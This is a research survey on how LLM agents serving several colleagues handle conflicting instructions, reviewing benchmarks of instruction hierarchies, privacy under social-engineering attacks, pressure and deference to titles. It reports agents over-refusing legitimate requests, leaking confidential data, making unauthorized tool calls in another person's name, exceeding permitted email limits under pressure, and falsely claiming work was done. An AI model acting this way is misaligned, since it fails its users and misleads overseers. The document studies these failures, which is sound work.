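Some researchers have asked whether models can follow a much finer ranking. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) object that the usual hierarchy has fewer than five levels and that developers fix these during training. One of their examples is a group chat, where administrators, moderators and ordinary members all share the user role although their authority differs.

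In their scheme, the software wraps each instruction in a tag that states its privilege. If I₁ to I_N are the instructions and v₁ to v_N their privileges, the model receives

M + f(I₁, v₁) + f(I₂, v₂) + … + f(I_N, v_N)

where f adds the tag, the plus signs join the pieces of text, and M is an opening note that explains how to settle conflicts. In one format the tags are ranks, and rank 1 beats rank 2. In the other they are scores, and the higher score wins, so the software can fit a new instruction between two existing ones without renumbering the rest. Because the tags belong to instructions, a single message can contain several ranks, which suits a serialized thread. For equal ranks, the note in the first format tells the model to follow the later instruction. If the software gave Ana and Ben the same rank, Ben would win once more.

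The researchers built a benchmark of 853 tasks to test the scheme. In 427 of them, the model writes a short program while following 12 style instructions, some of which conflict, such as one to indent with tabs and another to indent with two spaces. These tasks have up to 12 privilege levels and an average of 9.8 conflicts. The other 426 tasks are based on the instructions of 46 real agents, to which the researchers added conflicting instructions at up to seven levels. They assigned the privileges at random. A model passes a task only if it satisfies every instruction that should prevail, and in the programming tasks the code also has to work.

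Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the ten models they tested, scoring 42.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 39.5%, although OpenAI had reported more than 99% for the earlier GPT-5 on some tests with two levels. The researchers estimate that a perfect model could score at least about 80%, and that faulty tasks or grading might account for the rest. The table shows the programming tasks separately.

| Model | Code worked | Followed every winning style rule | Passed the whole task |
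|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 89.7% | 67.9% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.3% | 65.1% | 59.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.5% | 56.7% | 51.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 42.4% | 39.1% |

The models could evidently program, so most failures came from the style rules. But the all-or-nothing scoring makes the results look worse than they would for a single dispute. On average, six style rules should prevail in each task. If GPT-5.4 was equally likely to get each one right, and its errors were independent, then getting all six right 67.9% of the time means getting each one right about 94% of the time. An agent that misjudged one dispute in sixteen would still be a problem in a busy channel, but it would be far more reliable than "40% accuracy" suggests.

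Accuracy fell as the number of levels grew in programming tasks with 6, 8 and 12 levels and a constant number of winning style rules. It dropped in 11 of 12 comparisons between one step and the next. Between the 6-level and 12-level versions, the loss ranged from 6.8 percentage points for a small Qwen model to 24.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the number of conflicts also rose, from none to four to as many as 11, so part of the drop comes from having any conflicts at all. The comparison doesn't show how a model would handle 12 ranked colleagues of whom only two disagree.

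Details of the tags also affected results more than they should. Switching from ranks to scores lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on the programming tasks by 8.4 points and Opus 4.6's by 8.0, but raised Sonnet 4.6's by 2.3. In another test, Zhang and colleagues shifted each score by up to three points without changing the order, so the right answers stayed the same. GPT-5.4's result still switched between pass and fail in 16.4% of tasks. Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs, but a company that gave Chen a score of 90 would want the agent to behave the same way if it had chosen 92.

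Switching reasoning from off to high raised GPT-5.4's pass rate on the programming tasks from 15.5% to 60.9%. This is an argument against limiting a shared agent's reasoning to save money, because even a short message like "cancel that" may need more thought than its length suggests.

All of these models date from early 2026, and their successors are considerably stronger, so the scores probably understate what current models can do. Training has advanced too. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), published in June, describes training with five levels, up from three or four in earlier published methods. The method penalizes the model more for breaking a rule near the top than for breaking one near the bottom. Five levels allow ten different pairs that could conflict, while twelve allow 66, so training on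 more levels would require many more examples.

### From ranked instructions to ranked colleagues

With the tags, a shared agent would no longer have to infer from tone or job title whether Chen outranks Ben. The software already has each sender's user ID, so it could look up the sender's authority and attach it to the message before the model reads it. The benchmark assigns privileges at random, so a model can't pass by guessing which instruction sounds more official.

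Choosing the numbers is harder, and Zhang and colleagues assume that someone has already done it. A single number per person would be wrong for most teams. Ana should prevail on her report and Ben on his demo, so neither can rank higher overall. Because the tags apply to instructions rather than people, the software could rank Ben's "prepare a demo" high and his "drop the report" low, even in the same message. But something must first read the message, work out which task each part concerns and find that task's owner. If a language model does that, it has already done much of the work that the tags were supposed to make easier.

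Weighting errors by level has a similar problem. It makes sense when the top level forbids dangerous acts and the bottom level covers formatting, but a colleague's rank is a poor measure of how much harm an error does. Ignoring Chen's preference for blue charts does little harm, while wrongly canceling Ana's report may leave a customer waiting.

The conflicts in the programming tasks are also easier to notice than many conflicts in a team. Tabs and spaces are obviously alternatives, but Ana's report and Chen's order are not. A tag can mark Chen's order as the one that prevails, but it only helps if the model first notices the conflict.

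A ranking by itself also doesn't settle who may release the agent from its promise to Ana. Wei and colleagues leave that to Ana, anyone she names and company policy. If company policy lets Chen release the agent, a higher number on Chen's message could reflect that. Otherwise, the number would give Chen a power over Ana's work that nobody had decided to grant.

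## How well do current models follow the right person?

The best current models usually choose the right requests when given a clear ranking of colleagues. They are less reliable at serving several people at once, even when nobody disputes the ranking. Much of the evidence comes from Muses-Bench, a set of tests that Yang and colleagues built for agents with several principals. Its latest version covers 26 models and is led by GLM-5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, with an average score of 90.5. Summaries of the April version still list Gemini 3 Pro as the leader, with 85.6.

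### The formal model

The weighted sum of people's wishes given earlier is only part of the model behind these tests. In the full version, the agent looks for the action a that maximizes

w₁U₁(a; C₁, p₁) + w₂U₂(a; C₂, p₂) + … + w_N U_N(a; C_N, p_N)

subject to a ∈ F(C_shared, Π)

Uᵢ and wᵢ are defined as before. Cᵢ is the person's private information, and pᵢ is their role and level of authority. C_shared is information open to all authorized participants, such as a common calendar. Π is the organization's policy, and F is the set of actions it allows. In words, the agent should do as much as it can for everyone, weighted by priority, without taking a forbidden action.

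Under the policy's precedence constraint, the agent may not serve someone with less authority if that means failing someone with more authority who wants the opposite. Under its access constraint, the agent may reveal private information only to people the policy authorizes.

Precedence needs its own constraint because weights alone would let several juniors outvote a senior. Muses-Bench rates authority from 1 for an intern to 9 or 10 for top executives. Suppose Chen, at level 8, wants data exports to stop, while three colleagues at level 4 want them to continue. If the agent uses these levels as weights, stopping scores 8 and continuing scores 12, so the exports continue. The constraint rules out continuing before the agent adds up the scores. An older formula, still on Yang and colleagues' project page, has the weights but neither constraint.

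The three tests in Muses-Bench measure how well models obey a stated rule. They don't require models to balance weights or work out whose wishes should count for more. In the first test, higher authority always prevails. In the second, a list names the people who may see a protected item, whatever their rank. In the third, everyone counts equally, and a meeting has to suit all required attendees.

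### Choosing requests and carrying them out

The first test comes closest to the dispute between Ana, Ben and Chen. It has two parts, each with its own cases. In one part, with 304 cases, the model coordinates between 2 and 10 people and sorts their requests into those it accepts and those it refuses. Yang and colleagues grade the result with a selection F1 score:

F₁ = 2 × (requests rightly accepted) ÷ (requests accepted + requests it should have accepted)

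Suppose Chen tells the agent to stop all data exports and to draft a notice about the stop. Ana asks for a fresh export and for a summary of last month's complaints, and Ben asks for a demo that uses sample data. Only Ana's export conflicts with an order from someone of higher authority, so the agent should accept the other four requests. If it accepts Chen's stop, Ana's export and Ana's summary, it has accepted three requests, two of them rightly:

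F₁ = 2 × 2 ÷ (3 + 4) = 0.57

The score weights every error equally. An agent that accepted all five requests would score 2 × 4 ÷ (5 + 4) = 0.89, even though it would run the export Chen had just forbidden. An agent that obeyed Chen and refused everyone else would do nothing forbidden but score only 0.67. A team worried about data exports would want to see wrongly accepted and wrongly refused requests counted separately.

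In the other part, which has 1,298 cases, the model writes the responses people asked for. The prompt gives each person's authority level and the rule that the higher level prevails in a conflict. The requests contain conditions that a program can check, such as a 100-word limit. Execution accuracy is the share of these conditions that the responses meet.

### Protecting data and scheduling meetings

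In the second test, the model guards a confidential item, such as a salary database, and has a list of the people who may see it. Another language model plays the colleagues who ask for it, over up to ten rounds. In one of the four attack conditions, nobody tries to deceive the model. In the others, people falsely claim authorization, apply pressure or urgency, or act out a role. The privacy score is the share of unauthorized people who get nothing confidential, and the utility score is the share of authorized people who get what they asked for. Both are necessary, because a model that refused everyone would score 100 on privacy and 0 on utility.

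The third test has 216 cases about scheduling meetings. In half of them, everyone states their availability at the start, and in the other half the agent has to ask for some of it. The agent succeeds if it picks a time that suits every required participant.

### What the models scored

The table gives results for eight of the 26 models. The average covers all five scores.

| Model | Choosing requests (F1) | Carrying them out | Privacy | Utility | Meetings | Average |
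|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 83.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 75.6 | 92.2 | 97.6 | 74.8 | 73.1 | 82.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.9 | 79.9 | 77.3 | 97.5 | 62.5 | 82.6 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 68.2 | 88.4 | 99.6 | 60.1 | 49.0 | 73.1 |
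| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 | 72.1 |

Choosing the right requests and carrying them out are partly separate abilities. Grok 3 Mini chose poorly but followed instructions well. The small model Qwen3-4B did the reverse, scoring 83.8 for choosing and 57.9 for execution. The size of the gap between a model's two scores means little, because the two parts use different cases and scales, but the models clearly rank differently on each.

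GPT-5.2 mostly erred by accepting too few requests. On average it accepted fewer than half of those it should have, and it got the complete set right in only 11.2% of cases. Its score of 57.1 would therefore have been 11.2 under the all-or-nothing scoring that Zhang and colleagues use in their benchmark of ranked instructions. In a team, an agent like this might turn down Ben's demo even though there was no reason to refuse it.

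A newer model isn't always better at choosing whose instructions to follow. GPT-5.1 scored 94.5, GPT-5.2 scored 57.1, GPT-5.4 scored 74.4, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.9. A team that upgrades its agent's model should retest how the agent handles conflicting requests, even if the new model is stronger in general.

Many models protect confidential data by refusing people who are entitled to it. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never leaked anything but served only 60.4% of authorized requests, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 served nearly all of them and leaked far more often. GLM-5.3 did well on both, so the trade-off seems avoidable.

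Models also tend to protect privacy less well as a conversation goes on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. An average score can hide how many conversations go wrong. In a separate analysis, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with a privacy score of 77.8 but had disclosed information to an unauthorized person in 36% of cases.

The choice of model mattered more than the kind of attack. In one transcript, Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the literal wording of a rule but still violated it. It refused to open a vault for an unauthorized person, but after some social engineering it revealed the session ID while insisting that access to the vault was prohibited.

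Scheduling meetings was the hardest test. Even GLM-5.3 failed in a fifth of cases, and its success rate fell from 85.2% when everyone stated their availability at the start to 75.0% when it had to ask. Success also fell as groups grew from 2 to 20 people. Some weaker models declared agreement too soon. In one case, a required participant, Rupert, told Llama 3 70B that he could meet on Wednesday only at 11:00 or 14:00. The model announced a consensus on 10:30 and assured him that the time worked for him.

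### How much harm does disagreement do?

Yang and colleagues compared execution accuracy when people's requests were compatible and when they conflicted. With conflicting requests, accuracy fell from 94.2 to 86.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 94.2 to 91.2 for GLM-5.3, and from 86 to 62 for Claude Haiku 4.5. In *Harness-MU*, Fan, Nie and Dai (2026) reran the comparison on four models and found that accuracy fell for all of them, including from 93.2 to 87.0 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

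Yang and colleagues ran a control on four models that complicates the idea that disagreement causes the fall in scores. They kept only one person in each case, so nobody was left to disagree. In the conflict cases, they kept someone with the highest authority. If disagreement causes the fall, the fall should largely disappear in this control. Each cell in the table gives the score for cases without conflict, then the score for cases with conflict.

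| Model | Everyone's requests present | One person's requests only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.9, then 73.6 | 87.3, then 66.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.4, then 77.3 | 86.4, then 77.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.3, then 49.7 | 61.0, then 55.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 69.0, then 60.2 | 66.9, then 71.2 |

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the fall is 17 points with everyone present and 21 points with only one person. Disagreement can't explain the 21-point fall, so the requests in the conflict cases are probably harder. The same seems true of most of GPT-5.2's fall. With only one person, the fall shrinks from 18 points to 6 for GPT-4o mini and disappears for Qwen3-30B, which suggests that disagreement does confuse these two weaker models.

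Yang and colleagues didn't run the control on GPT-5.6 Sol or GLM-5.3, so nobody knows how much of the drop in those models' headline figures comes from people disagreeing. The rerun by Fan and colleagues doesn't show this either, because it used cases from the same benchmark without removing the other people.

### Serving one person at a time

A similar control on the meeting test gave a much clearer result. The participants and their constraints stayed the same, but one organizer who knew everyone's calendar answered all the agent's questions. Success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 63.0% to 94.4% when all availability was known at the start. Partial information still caused some failures, but Yang and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is keeping track of separate people.

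Some of the gain may come from the simulation, because the language model that plays the participants doesn't always behave sensibly and an organizer replaces several simulated participants with one. When Yang and colleagues used a weaker model to play the participants, success fell by 3 to 28 points, although the agents hadn't changed. Absolute success rates on this test are therefore weak evidence of how well agents would handle meetings among real colleagues. The gain is still large enough to support asking one person to collect a team's requests, at least for scheduling.

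With confidential data, all four models served authorized people better when nobody else was speaking, but the effect on privacy depended on the model. GPT-5.2 had withheld the item from many entitled people in a group, and its utility rose from 60.3 to 99.5 in private. Its privacy score fell from 100 to 68.1, however, as it leaked something in about a third of cases when alone with an attacker. GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-30B also leaked more in private, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score rose from 78.3 to 89.6.

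Yang and colleagues suggest that attackers in a group make models refuse too much, while the presence of legitimate users cues some models to follow the policy. Whatever the reason, a team that has tested its agent only in a shared channel can't assume it will treat Ben the same way in a direct message.

### Written policies, filters and job titles

Three further controls changed either what information the models had about authority or which requests reached them. The table shows the change in execution accuracy in the conflict cases, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a result whose 95% interval includes zero, which means it could easily be chance.

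| Change | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a written authority policy | −5.8 | +3.4* | −4.0* | +7.3 |
| Removing lower-authority requests | Not tested | Not tested | +15.3 | −5.2* |
| Giving junior titles the top authority | −6.7 | +0.5* | +0.9* | +0.1* |

The written policy was a verified register of everyone's identity, role and authority, plus a procedure for resolving conflicts. It clearly helped Qwen3-30B and clearly hurt Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even without it, the models had everyone's authority level and the rule that the higher level prevails, so the control measured the effect of adding detail, not the effect of having a policy at all. Still, a longer statement of the rules can evidently make a model worse at following them, so a team would have to test its own wording on its own model.

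Removing lower-authority requests before the model sees them helped GPT-4o mini a great deal, but Qwen3-30B may have got worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove context the model needs. The test also supplied the filter with the correct highest authority in each case, which real software wouldn't have. In a team, filtering would also remove too much. If the filter dropped all of Ben's messages because Chen outranks him, the agent would lose the demo request along with "drop the report".

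The test with job titles helps show whether an agent would follow Ana if she owned the report but had a junior job. Yang and colleagues gave the most authority in each case to the person with the most junior title, and told the models that authority follows ownership of the task. In 294 of the 368 cases, that person was a junior employee or an intern. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 6.7 points, so it apparently relied partly on the titles. The other three models showed no clear change, although the intervals are wide enough that each could have lost about 5 points.

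All four models in these controls are older than the top models in the main table. The differences among the four are probably more informative than their scores, because they mean a remedy that works for one model may fail on another.

### What Muses-Bench leaves out

Muses-Bench uses fictional people, created by combining job titles, temperaments and attitudes toward security. Human raters gave a sample of 60 cases an average plausibility score of 4.18 out of 5. But the sample came from the data and meeting tests and included no cases about conflicting instructions.

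Those cases are also tidier than a team's channel. The prompt gives everyone's authority as a number, but in Ana's team somebody would first have to decide how much authority each person has. The rule doesn't cover two people of equal rank, such as Ana and Ben. In the part about choosing requests, the model sorts them into accepted and refused, so it gets no credit for asking Chen what "all exports" means.

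All the instructions also arrive in a single message, and the model replies once. So the test doesn't cover cases like Ben cancelling on Wednesday a task that Ana requested on Monday, when the agent has already done half the work. Yang and colleagues didn't test whether the order of the requests within the message matters, which would be useful to know.

The order of conflicting instructions may affect which one a model follows. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (*Position, Role or Label?*, 2026) gave 14 open-weight models pairs of conflicting instructions and varied only how they arrived. When both were in one message, the first prevailed in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed one of the two. When they were in separate messages, it prevailed in only 23% to 63%. The instructions came from a user and a saved note, with no stated ranking, so the effect may be weaker when a model knows who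 outranks whom. If the effect holds for colleagues, an agent could favor the colleague who wrote first when its software packs a thread into one message, and the one who wrote second when the software sends the same words separately.

### Tests with owners, tools and live conversations

*MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to ownership. In one group of its cases, a person asks the agent to do something that a colleague controls, for instance because the colleague owns the account or is responsible for the work. The agent should do exactly what the colleague approved, refuse if the colleague rejected the action, and ask first if the colleague hasn't decided. Asking might also be right when Ben wants the agent to drop Ana's report.

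Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 79.2% of these cases in English, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 76.0%. To pass, a model had to meet every requirement of the case, including using the right tool when one was needed. The conversations were recordings, so models also had to tell who was speaking. But Xiong and colleagues report that the strongest models also made wrong decisions about people's instructions and permissions when they had clean transcripts, so misheard speech doesn't explain all the failures.

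*GroupTravelBench* (2026) focuses on the bargaining that Muses-Bench mostly leaves out. An agent plans a trip for several simulated people in a group chat. They don't share their preferences until the agent asks or violates a strong one. If two preferences are incompatible, the agent can ask a particular person to compromise, or it can split the group for a lower score. Nobody outranks anybody else, so the test covers cases like Ana and Ben's but not Chen's order.

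*μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks every action an agent takes on the way to its result, which none of these other tests does. It tests voice agents that serve groups of two to seven simulated people, who react to what the agent says and does. Each person has private goals and permissions. In about half of the 800 cases, the agent also uses working tools, for example to rebook a flight or change an invoice. The agent succeeds only if it meets everyone's goals, or properly refuses them, without revealing anything private.

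The best agent with tools, GPT-Realtime-2, succeeded in 65.4% of cases. Lin and colleagues also found unauthorized tool calls in 22% to 72% of cases, depending on the agent. These included calls in which the agent named the wrong person as the requester. When they counted cases with unauthorized calls as failures, GPT-Realtime-2's score fell to 52.5%. An agent can therefore reach the right result by using the wrong person's authority, and a team that checks only the result wouldn't notice.

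In one example, five people at a restaurant share an agent that runs on Gemini 3.8 Live. Blake has permission to split the bill by item, and Avery has permission to read the reservation. The agent first tries to read the reservation in Blake's name and gets an error. It then refuses to split the bill for Blake, which it could have done. When Cameron, who has no permissions, asks how many people are in the party, the agent looks it up twice in Avery's name and tells him.

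The software accepted Avery's name because it had no independent way to check who was speaking. An agent in Slack can check, because its software already has each sender's user ID. But knowing who is speaking may not be enough. Lin and colleagues gave MiniCPM-o 4.5, a much weaker open-weight model, correct labels for who was speaking, who was being addressed, and the owner and topic of each request. Its success rate rose by only 2.8 percentage points. Having people speak one at a time had already raised it by 7.4 points, but with all the researchers' help, the model still failed in more than two thirds of cases.

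## Do agents obey the latest, loudest or most senior-sounding person?

Chen's order to stop all data exports arrived after Ana's request, was blunt, and came from the head of the department. If the agent obeys it, the reason could be the order's timing, its tone or Chen's rank. The team would want to know which, because an agent that follows the most forceful message will also obey Ben if he types in capitals, and one that follows titles will obey any vice president who joins the channel. Researchers have tested all three influences, but mostly one at a time and seldom with two people who disagree.

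### The latest message

Training on single-user conversations and OpenAI's tie-breaker for instructions of equal authority could both lead models to favor the latest message in a team's channel.

Laddha and colleagues found that models usually followed the first of two conflicting instructions in a single message. They also tested instructions that arrived separately, as a user's message, a tool's output or a saved note. Each of their 1,080 scenarios combines a task with up to five incompatible instructions, such as five ways to capitalize a field name, and a program checks which one the model followed. When the instructions arrived separately, which one the models followed depended on the model family.

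| Model family | How often the later instruction won |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 69–89% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60–81% |
| gpt-oss | 51–58% |

So some models strongly favor the later instruction, while others barely do. This preference also depends on where the task appears. Qwen 3 followed the later instruction 17 to 29 percentage points less often when both instructions came before the task than when the task came first or between them. Laddha and colleagues suggest that an instruction after the task may read as a correction. Ben's reply in Ana's thread would be such an instruction. If the agent followed him, Ana might not hear about it, because at most 2.9% of the replies that followed one of two instructions mentioned a conflict.

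The test shows that order alone can decide a conflict between instructions. It doesn't show how often that happens between colleagues like Ana and Ben, because the test's instructions came from different sources rather than different colleagues.

Other experiments found the opposite problem, where models keep following an instruction after someone has withdrawn it. Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, asked models to add several empty functions to a short program, withdrew one of the requests, and checked whether they added that function anyway. The small model Qwen3-8B added the unwanted function in 1.1% of cases when there had been two requests and in 40.3% when there had been eight. Sometimes it also added a comment claiming that it had removed the function. Two stronger models never made this mistake in about 600 attempts each.

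These results are compatible with those of Laddha and colleagues. In their test, the later instruction told the model to do something else, whereas Zhu withdrew a requirement without replacing it. When Zhu added a one-sentence note that the requirement no longer applied, the error rate fell from 13.5% to 8.7%. A note that also said what to do instead lowered it to 4.7%. If this holds for instructions from colleagues, a weak model might act on "drop the report, prepare a demo" more reliably than on "drop the report".

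Zhu eliminated the error by replacing the conversation with a current list of requirements, although 7–11% of the resulting programs were in a format that the checking software couldn't read. Training a model to obey better may not help, since *StateWise* (2026) reports that a Llama model taught to follow constraints became more likely to keep following withdrawn ones. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), prompting an agent to disregard outdated facts in its memory lowered the rate of unsafe actions only from 43.1% to 37.2%, because nothing in the retrieved text showed which facts were outdated. Filtering those facts out beforehand prevented all unsafe actions in 1,620 trials.

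Zhu's conversations had only one user, who was entitled to withdraw the requirement, so they don't test whether a model would resist Ben's countermand. But they do show that an agent may ignore a countermand because it failed to update, rather than out of loyalty to the task owner.

### The most forceful message

Insistence could work because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training a model on their ratings can teach it to give way. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, tested whether agents give way in a fictional audit. An agent in the role of a senior associate estimated how much a company should set aside, for example for unpaid bills. Someone then called the estimate too high or too low and asked the agent to reconsider, without giving a reason. Wang ran the test on twelve combinations of model and reasoning level, some of them using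 GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 models.

An objection from a colleague of equal rank shifted the average estimate in seven of the twelve settings, compared with a neutral request to confirm the estimate. Only three of these shifts remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The objection had no effect on GPT-6 Astra in any trial. A bare objection can therefore change the estimates of some current models but not others.

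Adding an incentive to the objection backfired. Some messages hinted that the agent was about to be promoted or that the client might hire it. On a scale from 0 (the client's figure) to 100 (the audit team's figure), the agents moved an average of 5.8 points less toward the client after these hints than after an equally long remark about meetings or schedules. Many agents called the hint a threat to their independence.

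Wang's challengers pushed only once, but Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, tested repeated pressure in a simulated asset management firm. An agent running on a DeepSeek model had to email a quarterly update only to clients who met three conditions, including consent to marketing. A manager kept complaining that it was reaching too few people. The most forceful message demanded "a serious number by end of day", but none of the messages gave the agent permission to ignore the conditions. The table shows how often the agent emailed someone outside the permitted group because it had widened its own search.

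| Conditions in the agent's instructions | Pressure | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | None | 0 of 10 |
| Stated | Three messages | 2 of 15 |
| Stated | Six messages | 4 of 15 |
| Not stated | Six messages | 13 of 15 |

The rise from two violations to four could easily be chance. The difference between stating the limits and leaving them unstated is far larger, but it doesn't measure the effect of forcefulness, because Voroshilov didn't run the unstated version without pressure, and the agent might have emailed the wrong people anyway. The experiment shows that written limits can withstand a good deal of pressure, although in every run under sustained pressure the agent made at least one search that was too broad, even with the limits stated. The manager was also the only person giving the agent orders, so it never had to choose between an insistent colleague and a quiet one.

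Tone alone seems to matter less. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) found that raising the emotional intensity of a prompt produced "only modest additional change". That fits the confidentiality test by Yang and colleagues, in which the choice of model mattered more than the kind of attack, such as pressure or urgency.

Some experiments on tone also change what the message permits. In *Under Pressure* (2026), for example, the calm message asks for the most truthful answer, while the "pressure" message says that a narrow shortcut is acceptable. A model that takes the shortcut may be following new instructions rather than responding to stress. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) describes a cleaner design, in which only the words before the pushing sentence change. One of its 13 conditions is plain repetition, and others add an appeal to authority or an expression of despair.

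Pressure can also come from the situation. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) distinguishes urgent wording from circumstances that make following the rules slow, difficult or impossible. Ana's Friday deadline could push the agent towards the forbidden export even if her messages never sounded urgent.

### The most senior-sounding person

Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *Control Illusion* that models might learn from ordinary text to defer to job titles, because that text is full of employees doing what executives ask. They offer this as an explanation for the best-known results on the subject.

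They took 100 everyday writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan, and combined each with six pairs of incompatible requirements, one pair at a time. One pair asks for at least ten sentences and for fewer than five. They tested each combination twice, changing which requirement should prevail, which gave 1,200 cases that a program could mostly check by counting words or identifying the language.

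In the main test, the system message contained the requirement that was supposed to take priority, and the user's message contained the task and a conflicting requirement. Six models from 2024 obeyed a requirement given alone 75–91% of the time. When two requirements conflicted, the models obeyed the one in the system message only 10–46% of the time on average.

Geng and colleagues then put both requirements into one user message and attributed them to sources of different standing: a CEO and an intern, the journal *Nature* and a personal blog, or a large majority of experts and a minority. They tested three of the models. The table shows how often the models followed the requirement from the supposedly stronger source, counting only replies that satisfied exactly one requirement.

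| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that social rank influences models more than the system and user roles do. For each model, every social score is higher than the system score. But because they balanced the order and the labels, a label with no effect would score 50%. By that standard, the CEO had a clear advantage only with GPT-4o mini. Qwen showed little preference, and Claude followed the intern about twice as often as the CEO. The evidence for the influence of consensus is stronger, because all three models favored the majority.

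The system figures are also hard to interpret, because the system message always came first and the user's message came last. Laddha and colleagues point out that such a comparison changes position, role and label together. In their own test, an instruction placed first in the system message won only 6–17% of its conflicts in Qwen 3, similar to Geng and colleagues' 14.4% for an earlier Qwen model. Recency may therefore explain part of why models so rarely follow the system message. However, Geng and colleagues report that order had little influence within the single user message of the social test, unlike in Laddha and colleagues' results.

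An explicit rule worked much better than a title. In the 2025 version of *Control Illusion*, Geng and colleagues numbered the two requirements and told the model which one took priority. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then followed the correct one in 77% of cases, up from 20%, and GPT-4o mini in as many as 81%, up from 43%. This suggests that telling a team's agent "Ana decides about customer reports" would work better than putting a job title beside her name.

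### Inside one model

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, looked for these conflicts in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. Zeng expanded the earlier cases to 120,000 prompts and trained probes to predict which requirement the model's reply would satisfy, if either. Probes are simple classifiers, and these used the model's internal values just before it started its reply. They scored above 0.89 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the model's choice was largely predictable before it wrote anything. Their accuracy leveled off at about the tenth of the model's 32 layers.

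The patterns that predicted the outcome for the CEO, *Nature* and majority labels resembled one another but differed from those for system and user messages. Llama therefore seems to process social labels differently from formal roles.

Zeng also estimated how strongly each requirement pushed the model towards the first word of its reply, but only for system messages and majority opinion. The two requirements pushed in opposite directions, a sign of conflict, more often in the system–user cases (25.6%) than in the majority–minority cases (16.4%). Yet the system's requirement had at least as much influence as the user's in only 6.5% of cases, while the majority's had at least as much as the minority's in 71%. The exact numbers are uncertain, since the workshop abstract of *Who is In Charge?* gives 17% where the full paper has 25.6%.

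Zeng also tried adding the average difference between the two kinds of internal activity to the model while it answered, but this didn't strengthen the system message. In a test question about length, replies became shorter whichever role had asked for brevity. Zeng's work locates a signal in one model but doesn't explain why a model would follow the person with the more senior title, and its measurements of influence didn't cover the CEO and the intern.

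### Titles in newer tests

Later experiments suggest that a person's power or role matters more than their title. In *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), one agent wrongly reported that an outside vendor had caused a technical failure, and another agent reviewed the report. The wording was the same whether the reporter was a vice president who controlled the reviewer's staffing and performance ratings, a senior lawyer, an intern or an unlabeled agent. Each version ran 120 times across ten models.

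| Who reported the false cause | Reviews that publicly blamed the vendor | Reviews that opened no evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Vice president with power over the reviewer | 24 | 26 |
| Senior lawyer | 8 | 9 |
| Intern | 2 | 3 |
| Unlabeled agent | 5 | 4 |

Most of the harm came from reviewers not checking the evidence, and they seldom published something they privately doubted. They blamed the vendor in 37 of the 42 reviews where they opened no evidence, compared with two of the other 438. An agent might likewise accept Chen's order without asking whether "all exports" includes Ana's.

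A smaller follow-up tested the effects of title and power separately. In 48 runs on three models, power over the reviewer raised the error rate by 25 percentage points, whether the reporter was a vice president or an engineer. The title of vice president lowered it by 8 points, so there was no sign that the title alone did any harm. With so few runs, even the effect of power could be chance (p = 0.07), and Ma and colleagues chose two of the models because they had been susceptible before. If the effect of power is real, it would be risky to tell a team's agent that Chen reviews its performance when it only needs to know that Chen controls data access.

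Wang found similarly mixed results with newer models. In six of the twelve settings, an objection from the partner in charge of the audit moved the estimate more than the same objection from a peer. The difference was 25 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5, but there was no clear difference for Claude Opus 5.5 or in four of the five GPT-6 settings. Some extra deference may be appropriate, because a partner supervises an associate's work.

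Seniority also didn't help when the objector had an obvious interest in the result. When the client's chief financial officer called the estimate too high, the GPT-6 models, Opus and Sonnet never lowered it. The GPT-6 models and Opus changed the estimate almost only towards the more cautious figure, whoever objected. If agents in a channel behave the same way, they may obey an order to stop exports but not an order to resume them from someone equally senior.

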